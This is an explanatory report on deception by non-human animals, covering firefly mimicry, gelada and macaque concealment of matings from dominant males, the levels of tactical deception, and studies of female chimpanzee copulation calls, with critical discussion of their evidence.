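# Deception by non-human animals: suppressed calls, false alarms and whether deceiving requires intent

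## What do biologists mean when they say that an animal deceives?

Some insects, fish, birds and mammals gain by misleading other animals, and biologists call this deception. The word covers cases that seem to require very different amounts of understanding from the deceiver.

In a pine and oak forest in central Mexico, male *Photinus palaciosi* fireflies fly low and flash after dusk, and flightless females of their species answer with a glow from the plants below. Females of another species, *Photuris lugubris*, also answer the males. When a male comes within about five centimetres, the *Photuris* female rushes or jumps at him, and if she catches him she eats everything but the exoskeleton. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues explain in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (2024) that such hunters also get defensive steroids from their prey. *Photuris*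 fireflies cannot make these steroids, which protect the female and her eggs from predators.

Geladas are monkeys of the Ethiopian grasslands that live in units where one dominant male normally does the mating. Mating is noisy, with the female giving a shrill call afterwards and the male a loud one. When a female mates furtively with a subordinate male, however, the pair may stay silent. The psychologists Whiten and Byrne (1988) included a field record of this from the primatologist Robin Dunbar in *Tactical deception in primates*. Dunbar put the total number of such silent episodes, including some over grooming, at five or six. A three-year study of more than 200 wild geladas, which the University of Michigan announced in *Secret rendezvous* (2013), later provided stronger evidence.

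The firefly produces a false sign. The geladas, if they deceive anyone, do it by leaving out a true one.

### Signals, and why anyone responds to them

A signal is a behaviour or structure that evolved, or that an animal learned, because of its effect on those who perceive it. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, the biologists Searcy and Nowicki (2005), whose definitions much of the field uses, start from a slightly narrower version that counts only what natural selection has shaped or kept because it conveys information. Both versions exclude many things that convey information. Human sweat draws mosquitoes, but sweating did not evolve to inform them. A rival can learn something from an animal's body size, but size is not a signal unless it evolved for that purpose. A bird's tail is for flying, but its length becomes a signal if selection has extended it past the aerodynamic optimum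 because longer tails impress onlookers. The gelada's copulation call (a distinctive call that an animal gives just before, during or just after mating) looks like a signal in this sense, while the rustle of grass under the pair is not one, although it could reveal them just as well.

Early students of animal behaviour tended to assume that communication served the good of the species, so they saw no need to explain honesty. In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that selection mostly favours what helps the individual, so we should expect a signaller to manipulate its audience, and any information it shares is likely to be false. But selection also acts on the audience, as Searcy and Nowicki point out. If a signal misled most of the time, receivers that ignored it would do better than receivers that heeded it. Soon none would respond, and signallers would gain nothing by sending it.

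They resolve this with the idea of a signal that is "honest on average". A signal is reliable if some feature of it goes consistently with some fact about the signaller or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from knowing that fact. In some frogs, for example, larger males have deeper croaks. The correlation is often rather low, but the signal is still reliable if a female who attends to pitch does better, over many encounters, than one who disregards it. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect that in general, once evolution has reached an equilibrium, receivers should gain overall by responding. A minority of signals can still be false, and these work only because most of the others are true.

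Fireflies fit this account. A *Photinus* male that never approached an answering glow would be safe from *Photuris* but would leave no offspring. Males therefore still approach, but warily. They often hover within a metre of the predator for several minutes, trading flashes, whereas they would fly straight to a female of their own species. Maquitico and colleagues made 92 observations of hunting females. In nine of them, the female caught and ate a male, each time on her first attack of the night.

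### A definition without minds

For deception itself, Searcy and Nowicki take over three conditions that the psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986 and add one of their own, the benefit in 2a:

1. A receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller.
2. The receiver's response (a) benefits the signaller and (b) is the appropriate one if Y means X.
3. X is not in fact the case.

Their worked example is an alarm call, in which Y is the call and X is the presence of a predator. A bird hears the call and flees, which would be the right response if a predator were near. But there is no predator, and the caller benefits from the other bird's flight, so all the conditions hold.

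Animals cannot tell us what their signals mean, so Searcy and Nowicki base the claim that Y "means" X on two observable facts. Signallers usually produce Y when X is true, and receivers respond to Y in a way that benefits them when X is true. This does not require the receiver to believe anything or the signaller to think about the receiver. In the firefly example, an answering glow "means" a receptive *Photinus* female because it usually comes from one, and a male benefits from flying towards it when she is there.

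The benefit clause is meant to exclude mistakes. On Mitchell's three conditions alone, a bird that mistook a harmless shape for a hawk and called would be a deceiver. With the clause added, a false signal that does not benefit its sender is an error. Mitchell distrusted talk of benefit in animals because it usually reflects what a human observer thinks is good for them. Searcy and Nowicki reply that the word has a plain meaning in evolutionary biology, where an animal benefits from an act if the act increases the representation of its genes in later generations.

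Even when read strictly, the clause counts some mistakes as deception. Suppose the bird that panicked at a harmless shape has the food to itself once the others have fled. Every condition is met, but the bird benefited only by luck. To exclude such cases, we have to ask why the behaviour exists. Whiten and Byrne note that an animal may be deceived by accident, and that an act is deceptive from the actor's side only if its purpose is to deceive, whether that purpose is a functional design or a goal the actor has in mind.

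The two alternatives in that last remark correspond to the main division in the subject. **Functional deception** is behaviour that evolution or learning has selected because misleading others benefits the deceiver, whatever the deceiver understands. **Intentional deception** is behaviour that an animal performs in order to make another believe something false. In The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead*, Brandon Wheeler, who studies alarm calls in capuchin monkeys, said the difference is whether the deceiver understands that it is creating a false belief. The firefly's glow is functional deception, and her hunting, as described, can be explained without intent.

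Evolutionary biologists can often stop at the functional definition. Searcy and Nowicki regard mental states as largely irrelevant to their own question, because a false alarm harms its hearers and benefits its sender to the same degree whether or not anyone intended or believed anything. For researchers who study animal minds, the intention is what makes the case interesting. Functional deception is defined by its effects and intentional deception by the sender's intention, so one act can be both. An animal might also intend to deceive and gain nothing by it, which would be only intentional deception. The biological definitions do not settle the philosophical dispute over whether the word "deception" properly applies to acts without such an intention.

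### Tactical deception and its three levels

Most work on monkeys and apes uses a different term, "tactical deception". Whiten and Byrne had watched baboons in the wild and wanted a name for behaviour more flexible than a firefly's mimicry. In one of their records, a young adult male attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running over the hill with aggressive grunts. The attacker stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley. The adults stopped and stared too, and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley through binoculars and found neither a predator nor another troop.

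They called this **tactical deception** and defined it as an act from the animal's normal repertoire, used rarely and in a different context from its usual, honest one. Another individual who knows the actor must be likely to misinterpret the act, and the actor must gain from it. Baboons ordinarily scan the horizon when they have spotted something, but here there was nothing to spot. Rarity matters because the victim knows the actor, and animals that live in a stable group and recognise one another can learn to disregard a companion that gives false signals too often. A shorter version from 1990, quoted in Oesch (2016), *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, requires only that the act come from the normal repertoire and that another individual be likely to misinterpret it, to the actor's advantage. It leaves out rarity, familiarity and the difference in context.

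Neither version mentions what the actor understands. The baboon may have wanted his pursuers to think that a leopard was coming, or he may equally have looked up by chance during an earlier chase, found that the chase ended, and done it again. Osvath and Karvonen say in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (2012) that tactical deception can often occur without the deceiver having any idea that the other holds a false belief.

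In *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour*, the primatologists Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues (2015) draw on Byrne and Whiten to distinguish three levels of deception, which they use to study how macaques conceal matings from the alpha male.

At level 1 the actor uses a signal or action in an unusual context, which misinforms a competitor, who loses out as a result. Simple learning by reward and punishment can produce this. The tactic must still be aimed at gaining the benefit, so a low-ranking male who already lives at the edge of the group, and mates there because females come to him, is not deceiving anyone. Level 1.5 adds perspective taking, which means working out what another individual can see or hear (Overduin-de Vries and colleagues define the level by sight alone). At level 2 the actor tries to change what the other knows, which requires a theory of mind, the ability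 to attribute mental states such as knowledge and belief to others.

The examples of hiding in the table come from their paper. The last column carries the same steps over to sound.

| Level | What the actor takes into account | Hiding a mating from view | Silencing a mating call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What has paid off before | The pair moves away from the alpha male, or goes behind a screen by following the rule "avoid seeing the audience" | The pair keeps quiet because calling has led to attacks |
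| 1.5 | What the other can see or hear | The pair hides completely, tails included, and checks on the audience through peepholes | The pair keeps quiet when it works out that the dominant male could hear |
| 2 | What the other knows | The pair also takes a detour to the screen, but only while the audience is watching, to conceal that it means to hide | The pair keeps quiet so that the dominant male will not know of the mating |

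The half-step marks a real difference. In *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), Byrne and Whiten compared a large catalogue of observers' reports across species. Reports suggesting that an animal had worked out another's line of sight came from monkeys and apes generally, while those implying that it had attributed intentional states to another came mostly from great apes, especially chimpanzees. These were field records, many of them of single incidents. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues, relying mostly on later studies, were stricter, judging that the evidence for deception in monkeys best fitted level 1. In their own study, macaques hardly used the screens and instead kept their distance from the alpha male.

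The levels are much easier to tell apart in theory than in the field. A monkey that had learned from punishment alone to be silent when a big male is within thirty metres would behave very much like one that had worked out what he could hear. Osvath and Karvonen give a visual equivalent, in which an animal may know from experience what tends to happen when another's face points its way but have no concept of seeing. Evidence for the higher levels has to come from situations in which a learned rule and real understanding would lead to different behaviour. Whiten and Byrne asked in 1988 for observations of this kind about sound, in which an animal acted more or less quietly depending on how likely another was to hear it, but they had no clear case.

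### Words that change meaning between authors

Researchers do not all use these terms as this report does. Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, uses "tactical or functional deception" as two names for one thing, and Oesch also treats the terms as interchangeable. Aliza le Roux, who led the gelada study, distinguishes them. In CBS News' *How baboons keep sexual infidelity hush-hush*, she describes functional deception as seizing an opportunity that arises, as when macaques mate while no troublesome bystander is around, and tactical deception as actively doing something to avoid discovery. By that definition, the geladas' silence makes their deception tactical. Liesbeth Sterck, a co-author of the macaque paper, replied that the silence could simply be learned and proved no more than her own macaque work had. Their disagreement is partly about geladas and partly about the term, since learned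 silence would still count as tactical deception at level 1.

d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, divide the territory differently again. They split tactical deception into a non-intentional and an intentional kind. Their example of the non-intentional kind is a gull that drums on the ground with its feet. Earthworms come up as if a mole were digging towards them, and the gull eats them. The gull does this on purpose, but it has only learned that drumming brings food. These authors also use a four-step scale of Mitchell's, on which learned deception is the third level and intended deception the fourth, so a "level" in one paper may not match a "level" in another.

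From here on, "functional" and "intentional" have the meanings given above, and "level 1", "level 1.5" and "level 2" refer to the scale in the table. "Tactical" appears where researchers use it, and by itself it implies nothing about what an animal understands.

**Withholding**, as in the gelada, is not giving a signal that an animal would normally give, so that others stay uninformed. **Active falsification**, as in the *Photuris* female, is giving a signal when the thing it normally goes with is absent. Wheeler calls these passive and active deception, and notes that biologists accept the active kind more widely.

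Silence can fit the definition if Y is the absence of a call and X is the absence of a mating. The dominant male hears nothing and carries on feeding, which is the appropriate response if no mating is happening, and the mating pair benefits. Marc Hauser, who popularised the term "functional deception", counts withholding as deception for much the same reasons. Searcy and Nowicki see little use for this idea where the parties have no reason to expect cooperation from each other, such as in contests and mate choice. A subordinate male and the dominant male whose mate he is courting are rivals of this kind. If the dominant male has no reason to expect a call, the quiet pair has concealed the mating from him, but it takes a further argument to show that they have deceived him.

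## Do monkeys hide their matings from dominant males?

Subordinate male geladas have good reason to hide their matings, but the landscape offers almost no cover. The dominant male of a unit, called the **leader male**, lives with one to twelve related females and their young. Some units also have one or more subordinate males, called **follower males**. Bachelors stay in all-male groups at the edge of the herd. According to *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, they get access to females mainly by challenging and defeating a leader.

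Followers help leaders to fend off these challenges. Lerner (2012) wrote in a report for the University of Pennsylvania that leaders with a follower keep their position 30 per cent longer than leaders without one. Yandell wrote in *Behavior Brief* that followers father around 17 per cent of the young. Lerner added that it was not clear whether leaders let followers mate as a reward or merely declined to punish them. A follower has no need to hide his matings from a leader who tolerates them.

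In Ethiopia's Simien Mountains, where the main study took place, a leader's rival for paternity is usually a follower in his own unit, not a male from outside it. Miller, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues (2021), in *Extragroup paternity in gelada monkeys, Theropithecus gelada, at Guassa, Ethiopia*, found that outsiders had fathered 17 of 88 offspring at Guassa, but that such paternity is absent or rare in the Simien Mountains.

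Le Roux pointed out in the University of Michigan announcement that open grassland offers no place to hide, and the usual mating duet between a leader and a female carries more than 30 metres. In most monkeys that call while mating, only the female calls. Zanoli, Gamba and colleagues (2021) describe a longer exchange in *Inter-sexual multimodal communication during mating in wild geladas*. The female may call as she approaches, the male typically calls throughout the mating, the female sometimes joins in, and both may call afterwards. A pair that wants to escape notice can wait until the leader is some way off, but both animals also have to hold back most of these calls.

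A leader's females are silent most of the time, and when one of them calls during mating, he is usually her partner. He is used to silence, so a pair that mates quietly may do no more than leave him uninformed. But he would probably learn a good deal from overhearing a follower. Palagi and Bergman (2021), in *Bridging Captive and Wild Studies*, describe an experiment in which Thore Bergman played males' grunts to leaders from behind a visual barrier. Leaders reacted to males from elsewhere in their own band as they did to strangers. They seemed to recognise only the voices of males in or close to their own unit, so a follower is one of the few males a leader could identify by voice.

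### What the gelada study found

Le Roux, Bergman and three colleagues followed 19 gelada units from January 2009 to December 2011 and published their results in 2013. They recorded 939 matings between leaders and their females and 93 between females and subordinate males, according to Live Science's *Gelada Baboons Keep Sexual Infidelity Hush-Hush*. Matings with subordinates were more likely when the leader was at least 20 metres away, and the animals were much less likely to call during them. Palagi and Bergman add that both sexes held back their calls, and that calling varied with distance from the leader, which the researchers used to measure the risk of detection.

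A normal duet carries more than 30 metres, so a leader 20 metres away could still hear a pair that called as usual. The pair's silence is also harder to explain by opportunity than their distance from him. A follower and a female may mate far from the leader simply because he has wandered off, but his being far away gives them no reason to be quiet and, if anything, makes calling safer.

The recorded difference in calling is probably smaller than the real one. Human observers also notice matings partly by the noise, so the matings they missed were probably quiet ones, and more of those would have involved subordinates.

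### Punishment by leader males

Live Science reported that about a fifth of the matings with subordinates ended in aggression from the leader, who rushed at the pair and tried to bite them. According to the University of Michigan, leaders violently chased the pair apart but seldom mated with the female afterwards. The researchers took this as a sign that the leader was not competing directly for that mating, and inferred that leaders punish such pairs whenever they can.

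The attacks make it unlikely that leaders permit their followers to mate in return for help against bachelors. It is less certain that the attacks count as "punishment". Biologists generally use that word for aggression that leaves the punisher worse off at the time but benefits him later, because the victim is less likely to repeat the offence. Le Roux told Live Science that the attacks had little lasting effect, and most of the animals soon mated in the same way again. An attack might still benefit the leader immediately by interrupting a mating before the follower ejaculates, whether or not the leader then mates with the female himself.

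The other four-fifths of cases, in which the leader did not attack, don't show that hiding works either. He may not have noticed the mating, or he may have noticed and not attacked, perhaps because he was far away or needed the follower. Silence would benefit the pair only if leaders attacked silent pairs less often than noisy ones at the same distance. The evidence that distance helps is better. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues cite the gelada study as evidence that matings further from a bystander are less likely to be disturbed.

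### Do geladas track what the leader can hear?

Le Roux thinks the pairs probably take into account what the leader can see and hear, which would put them at level 1.5. Sterck objected that learning would be enough to explain their behavior.

Monkeys could certainly learn to hide their matings without any idea of what the leader can hear. A young female might call as usual while mating with a follower and be attacked by the leader. Another time she happens to be quiet, and nobody interrupts. After enough of these experiences, she calls less when the leader is near. The animals kept mating with followers despite the attacks, which would count against learning only if they should have learned to stop. Most such matings went unpunished, so there was plenty of reward for continuing. Learning would change when and how the animals mate, which could be tested by comparing the same pair's calling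 and distance from the leader before and after an attack.

The animals varied their calls with the leader's distance, but le Roux's and Sterck's accounts both predict this, so it does not favour one over the other. It is stronger evidence against explanations in which the leader plays no part.

Geladas might call less when a female mates with a follower for reasons other than concealment. Zanoli and colleagues argue that a female gelada's mating calls are signals to her partner that help to keep him aroused and coordinate the mating. She might have less to gain from signalling to a follower, whether or not the leader is listening. Matings with followers might also be hurried or less exciting. Zanoli and colleagues treat the male's calls as a sign of arousal, and in 187 recorded matings they found that males called more when the partners made eye contact and when the female gave a distinctive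 call near the end. If matings with followers involve less eye contact or break off early, followers would call less even without trying to hide. This is a guess, because all the males in those recordings were leaders. Males in the same recordings also called more when their partners gave fewer calls during the mating itself, which is evidence against the idea that males automatically go quiet when females do.

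On either of these accounts, a female and a follower should be about equally quiet wherever the leader is. If Palagi and Bergman's statement about distance holds for the same pairs on different occasions, neither account is a complete explanation.

Fear is harder to rule out, because an animal that is tense near a larger male may fail to call without trying to keep quiet. *Oestrous females avoid mating in front of adult male bystanders* (Baniel, Delaunay and colleagues, 2019) reports that, among wild chacma baboons in Namibia, another adult male was within five metres in 378 of 2,076 routine checks on fertile females, but in only 3 of the 173 matings that females started. Mate-guarding males, who are typically high-ranking, mated whether or not other males were nearby. Baniel and colleagues think the females were avoiding later aggression, although their earlier research had found no sign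 of males punishing females in the fifteen minutes after a mating with a rival. They leave open whether the females' behaviour is simple avoidance or something more complex.

Those baboons avoided mating rather than mating silently, but the same fear could suppress a call. A learned rule may also work through fear, so the two explanations overlap. They differ in whether the silence is a tactic. If it is only a by-product of fear, it may conceal the mating very well and still fall short of level 1, which requires the behaviour to be aimed at the benefit. Natural selection could still have favoured animals that stop calling near a dominant male, in which case the silence would be functional concealment but not a tactic.

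Several kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- **The same partners with a different audience.** *Heaven It's My Wife!*, a study of canaries, shows how to do this in captivity. In *Heaven It's My Wife! Male Canaries Conceal Extra-Pair Courtships*, the experimenters put each of 21 males with a receptive female for three ten-minute periods, with a neighbouring cage that was empty, held a familiar female, or held the male's own mate. The partner stayed the same throughout, so she could not account for a change in the male's behaviour. In the wild, the nearest equivalent is to compare one female and one follower with the leader at different distances.
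- **Followers who become leaders.** A male who takes over the unit keeps his voice and, for the most part, his partners, but no longer has a leader to hide from. If he was quiet because of the leader, he should become loud.
- **A leader who is near but cannot hear.** In a strong wind, animals that follow the rule "be quiet when he is close" should still be quiet, and so should frightened ones. Animals that work out what he can hear should call more freely.
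- **Which way the leader is facing.** The chimpanzee study *Gestural Communication and Mating Tactics in Wild Chimpanzees* rests on the fact that a dominant male notices a silent gesture only if he is looking, but can hear a noisy one with his back turned. A gelada pair that kept track of both senses would take its chance when the leader turned away, and would still be silent. With the leader facing them on open grass, silence would gain them little and they should wait. A pair that went by distance alone would ignore which way he was facing.

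Even a result suggesting that monkeys consider what the leader can hear would need careful interpretation, since a monkey could learn from experience that windy days are safer. The first few cases would be the best evidence, because the animal would not yet have had a chance to learn. There is good evidence that geladas mate more quietly with followers, and the leader's presence is probably part of the reason. Le Roux's interpretation may be right, but these results can be explained without it.

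### Would macaques use a screen?

In 2015, two years after her comment, Sterck and her colleagues published an experiment that addressed the cognitive question more directly by giving macaques something to hide behind.

Macaque groups contain several adult males, and the highest-ranking one, the alpha male, can disrupt the matings of others. *Sneaky Monkeys*, by Overduin-de Vries, Massen and colleagues, found that captive female rhesus macaques and non-alpha males mated with each other almost only when the alpha male was out of sight. Monkeys can end up out of his sight in many ways, some of which don't require them to consider what he can see. For the screen experiment, Overduin-de Vries and colleagues listed six strategies that could result in hidden matings.

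| Strategy | Level of deception | What observers should see |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting peripheral locations | None | Females visit males who already live at the edge of the group; the males go no further out than usual |
| Creating peripheral locations | 1 | Both partners are further from the alpha male than usual |
| Mating near opaque objects | 1 | Matings cluster near screens, on either side |
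| Mating behind opaque objects | 1 | Matings cluster on the side away from the alpha male |
| True intentional hiding | 1.5 | The pair conceals itself completely and keeps a watch on the audience |
| Intentional deception | 2 | The pair also disguises its approach to the screen, but only when the audience is watching |

The researchers watched two groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques in outdoor enclosures for 567 hours. They had a different reason to expect each species to hide its matings. Rhesus alpha males are thought to be less tolerant, so a pair has more to fear from being seen. Long-tailed macaques often mate in a single short mount, which is easier to hide behind a screen than the repeated mounts of rhesus macaques.

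For the rhesus groups, the team built screens a little over a metre high and wide. Some were opaque, some were transparent, and some had only the top or bottom half opaque, to test whether any preference depended on blocking the view. Two stood in the enclosure at a time, and the team moved them daily so that the monkeys could not learn that one spot was safe. The monkeys hardly used these screens. In one rhesus group, the team then left two larger opaque screens in place for 31 days. For the long-tailed macaques, they hung three-metre screens from the ceiling, with a beam to sit on at each side, and put up similar beams without screens to check whether the monkeys just liked a raised seat. The last group had an enclosure about twice the size of the others, and one of its screens had 51 peepholes through which a hidden pair could have watched the alpha male.

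The screens did not make much difference. Among the rhesus macaques, only 3 of 745 sexual interactions between females and non-alpha males took place near a screen, and among the long-tailed macaques, 11 of 220 did. The pair was on the hidden side in 6 of these 14 cases and on the side visible to the alpha male in 8. Fourteen cases are too few to exclude a modest preference for the hidden side, but the more important result is that so few sexual interactions took place near the screens. The monkeys were not afraid of the screens, since they sat on them and played around them at other times.

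Instead, the pairs mated further from the alpha male. The researchers compared each animal's distance from him during sexual behaviour with its distance at other times. In both species, females and non-alpha males were further from him during sex. Non-alpha males usually stayed further from him than females did. The researchers concluded that both partners were creating distance, because the males' own distance should not have changed if females had simply been visiting them where they usually stayed.

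Another possible explanation is that the whole group was more spread out when mating happened, which would have put every animal further from the alpha male. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues could check this for the long-tailed macaques. They measured how far apart the non-mating animals were during each sexual interaction, and paired it with a moment without sex when the group was about equally spread out. The effect remained in both sexes, with a larger estimate for females. They could not make the same correction for the rhesus macaques because they had recorded only the mating pair and the alpha male during sexual behaviour, so the evidence from the long-tailed macaques is stronger.

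The correction leaves another problem unresolved. Monkeys move about all day, so a pair that mated only when both partners happened to be far from the alpha male would also be farther from him on average during sex, even if they never walked away from him in order to mate. To show that a pair "actively" moved away, as the researchers say, one would want to follow its movements in the minutes beforehand. The same doubt applies to the 20 metres in the gelada study. In both cases the animals were clearly sensitive to where the dominant male was, but they may have waited until he was far away instead of moving away themselves.

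### Why the macaque result fits level 1 and no higher

If the pairs did create the distance, level 1 is enough to explain it. A monkey that mates close to the alpha male is more likely to be interrupted than one that mates further away, so reward and punishment could teach it to keep its distance without any understanding of lines of sight. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues found nothing that required a more complex explanation. They had planned to treat a preference for the far side of a screen as grounds for a further experiment, but they found no such preference. Even if they had, it would not have ruled out level 1, since a monkey could learn that preference in the same way.

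Macaques may still be able to work out what others see. *Monkeys Try to Hide Illicit Hookups* (Preston, 2015) describes a food test in which subordinate long-tailed macaques preferred to take food that a dominant monkey could not see. The researchers considered three reasons why the same species might not use this ability when mating.

The monkeys may have had less to fear when mating than when taking food. The researchers doubt this because aggression was about equally common in the two situations, but their figures support that better for rhesus than for long-tailed macaques. In the food test, which used long-tailed macaques, 52 per cent of the attempts to take food in full view met with aggression. In their earlier mating studies, alpha males reacted aggressively to about half of the rhesus pairs in view, but to only about a quarter of the long-tailed pairs. Lower motivation to hide matings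 therefore remains a serious possibility.

Using a screen to hide a mating may also require planning that the food test did not. In the food test, a monkey only had to choose between pieces of food that were already there. To hide a mating, it would have to go to the screen beforehand, which means imagining a situation that does not yet exist. It could also learn by accident that screens help, but so few matings happened near them that it had hardly any chance to do so. Two animals also have to hide at the same time, which may be harder than one animal taking food on its own.

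An unpublished experiment mentioned by Overduin-de Vries and colleagues suggests that consequences matter more to macaques than being seen. Long-tailed macaques at first tended to mate behind opaque screens but later stopped doing so, probably because wire mesh kept the alpha male from reaching them. Evidence from a third species also points towards learning. *Tactical deception in sociosexual behaviour of stump-tailed macaques (Macaca arctoides)* (2021), an exploratory study of one group, reports that subordinate males took part in more sexual interactions in a section of the enclosure where the alpha male was absent. The researchers judged this consistent with learning by reward and punishment.

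Distance may also explain some of the more impressive reports from free-ranging monkeys. On Cayo Santiago, an island colony of rhesus macaques, observers have seen pairs mate behind cover or down a cliff, which looks like deliberate hiding. But on rough ground, the further a pair moves from the alpha male, the more likely a rock or bush is to block his view, whether or not either monkey has thought about what he can see.

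## Do female chimpanzees and baboons silence copulation calls because of who is listening?

Subordinate geladas and macaques must avoid a dominant male when they mate, but for a female chimpanzee the dangerous listener may be another female. Chimpanzee communities split into small parties with changing membership, and in thick forest the members of a party often cannot see one another. They can still hear a mating, because the female's copulation call, a rhythmic run of high-pitched squeaks or screams, carries about 50 metres. A listener could also learn which female was mating, because each female's calls are distinct, according to Fallon, Neumann and colleagues (2016) in *Female chimpanzees adjust copulation calls according to reproductive status*.

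Females call during only some matings. In 2008 researchers in Uganda reported that low-ranking female chimpanzees called less when high-ranking females were nearby, and this became the best-known evidence that apes hide matings by keeping quiet. Whether it shows concealment depends partly on what the calls are for, because a female who gains nothing by calling has a reason to be silent even when there is nobody to hide from.

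### What the calls might be for

In her thesis, *Courtship Communication in the Wild Chimpanzees of Budongo, Uganda*, Fallon (2016) counts 14 published explanations of primate copulation calls. Most assume that a call helps the female reproduce by affecting males. Four of the explanations matter most for chimpanzees and baboons.

| Explanation | How calling would benefit the female | What observers should see |
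|---|---|---|
| Inciting male competition | Stronger males arrive and displace a weaker partner | More calls with low-ranking partners, and more aggression after calls |
| Sperm competition | Several males mate with her in quick succession, and their sperm compete | A shorter wait for the next mating after a call |
| Confusing paternity | Many males could be the father, so fewer have reason to kill the infant and more may support her | Calls when important males can hear, with no peak at ovulation |
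| Advertising fertility | Males learn when mating is worth the effort and risk | More calls around ovulation |

These explanations overlap, because a call that attracts several males leads to both sperm competition and uncertain paternity. Seeing extra males arrive would therefore not show which benefit selection had favoured. Their predictions about ovulation differ more clearly. Calls that advertise fertility should peak when the female can conceive, whereas calls that confuse paternity should not reveal that time, because a male who could identify it might guard her then and be fairly sure that the infant was his.

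All four explain why a female would call. Concealment explains why she would sometimes hold back, but only if a listener would punish her for calling. Townsend, Deschner and Zuberbühler (2008), in *Female Chimpanzees Use Copulation Calls Flexibly to Prevent Social Competition*, proposed that low-ranking females face this risk from higher-ranking females. Female chimpanzees leave their home community at adolescence and join another, where they compete with the residents for good feeding areas and perhaps for males. Residents sometimes attack newcomers severely. In the Budongo Forest in Uganda, where the team worked, females had also led attacks on other females' infants.

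### Seven females in the Budongo Forest

Townsend and colleagues followed seven adult females of Budongo's Sonso community over two field seasons in 2006 and 2007. They recorded 287 matings and noted which other chimpanzees were within 50 metres. The females called during 104 of the matings, or 36 per cent.

All seven females called more often with high-ranking males than with low-ranking ones. The competition explanation predicts the reverse, since a female who already has a high-ranking partner has little need to attract a better one. Calls did not lead to more aggression, and females did not mate with a different male any sooner after calling. The team also used urine hormone levels to date ovulation in six cycles from three of the females, who were no more likely to call on their fertile days.

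Townsend and colleagues therefore favoured paternity confusion. When a female mates with a high-ranking male, other high-ranking males are usually close by, so her call reaches the males whose support is most valuable. However, the number of adult males in the party did not affect whether a female called. This fits the explanation poorly, because a call that attracts males should be more useful when more of them can hear it. Perhaps the rank of the listening males matters more than their number.

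Female listeners did seem to affect calling. The five lower-ranking females called less when more adult females were in the party, and also when the party included females of equal or higher rank. The drop was clearest when they mated with high-ranking males, with whom they otherwise called most. Townsend and colleagues thought these females were trying to conceal their sexual activity.

The team also had some evidence that silence protected females. Other chimpanzees reacted aggressively to 35 of the 287 matings, and the female had called in 9 of those 35. In four of those nine cases, a high-ranking female who had probably not seen the mating severely attacked a low-ranking female. By the paper's figures, the four low-ranking females called in about 73 matings and were silent in about 116. High-ranking females attacked after four of the matings with calls and none of the silent ones. This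 is suggestive, but four attacks are very few. Townsend and colleagues also do not break these matings down by whether a high-ranking female was within earshot, so we cannot judge how much difference silence made.

### How much can five females show?

For the audience tests, the team drew 18 matings at random from each female. They then left the two high-ranking females out of the tests on female listeners, citing small samples, although one of them, the alpha female, had contributed 50 matings to the study. This removed a useful comparison, because if females are quiet to avoid trouble with their superiors, the alpha female should call as freely with other females nearby as without them. Townsend and colleagues mention signs that these two females behaved differently from the rest, but they give no figures.

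That left 90 matings from five females, and the simpler tests treated them as 90 independent events. If one female called in half of her matings and usually travelled with few other females, while another seldom called and usually travelled with many, pooling their matings would show fewer calls in front of larger female audiences. This would happen even if neither female changed her behaviour because of who was listening. Such differences could have affected these results, because the five females' overall calling rates ranged from 11 to 53 per cent.

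Townsend and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for each female's identity, and the effect of the female audience remained, so the result doesn't depend only on pooling. But five females are a weak basis for a claim about female chimpanzees in general, and the probability values for the female audience, all between 0.02 and 0.05, were not far below the usual threshold. The team called for data from more females and other sites.

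### A larger study of the same community

Between 2011 and 2014, Fallon filmed 1,157 matings in the Sonso community, about four times as many as in the earlier study. The 20 females involved, 13 of whom had given birth, called in 48.1 per cent of the matings. Fallon and colleagues analysed the matings with a model that accounted for the identity of both partners and confirmed that females call more with high-ranking males.

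Fallon and colleagues found no effect of the female audience. The presence of mothers within 50 metres made no detectable difference to calling, whether or not the caller was a mother herself. They acknowledge that their larger study did not reproduce the best-known result of the smaller one.

Male listeners did seem to matter this time. When more high-ranking males were present, females who had never given birth called less, while mothers called more. The evidence that the two groups differed is fairly good, but the evidence that mothers called more is weaker, because the estimate for mothers alone was also compatible with no change.

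Fallon and colleagues think the females without young probably fell quiet out of fear. These females called more than mothers overall, perhaps because males prefer mothers and the others have to advertise. Their calling also rose more steeply with the length of the mating, which the researchers suggest may reflect excitement or fear in inexperienced animals. Fear of dominant males is a rather flexible explanation if it can both raise and lower calling, but it is still a serious alternative to concealment, as it was for the geladas.

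Fallon and colleagues suggest that mothers call to incite competition when several high-ranking males can hear. If so, males should behave differently after a call, and Fallon looked for this in her thesis. After a call, the female's next mating came no sooner than after a silent mating, her next partner was no higher in rank, and the number of males in the party was no more likely to grow. Mothers tended to gain male company whether they had called or not.

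Fallon suggests that males had little reason to seek out a calling female when so many others were available. Copulation calls can affect males in other species. In an experiment she cites, female Barbary macaques mated sooner, and with the higher-ranking of two males, after researchers played back their calls. But neither Budongo study found that chimpanzee calls led to a quicker next mating, so their benefit to the female is still inferred.

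### Why did female listeners matter in only one study?

In the earlier period at Budongo, few females were cycling at once, and infants were at high risk from other females. In the later period, up to ten females had full sexual swellings on the same day, and the main danger to infants came from males. Fallon and colleagues think that females may by then have had less reason to worry about other females hearing them.

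This is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and it fits poorly with another of their assumptions. They expected females to compete most for males when many were cycling together, so if low-ranking females keep quiet to avoid sexual competition, female listeners should have mattered more in the later study. The explanation works only if the earlier silence had to do with the danger to infants. The later data might help to test this explanation, because the number of fully swollen females varied from none to ten and averaged three. Female listeners should have had the most effect on days with the fewest swollen females, but Fallon and colleagues do not report that comparison.

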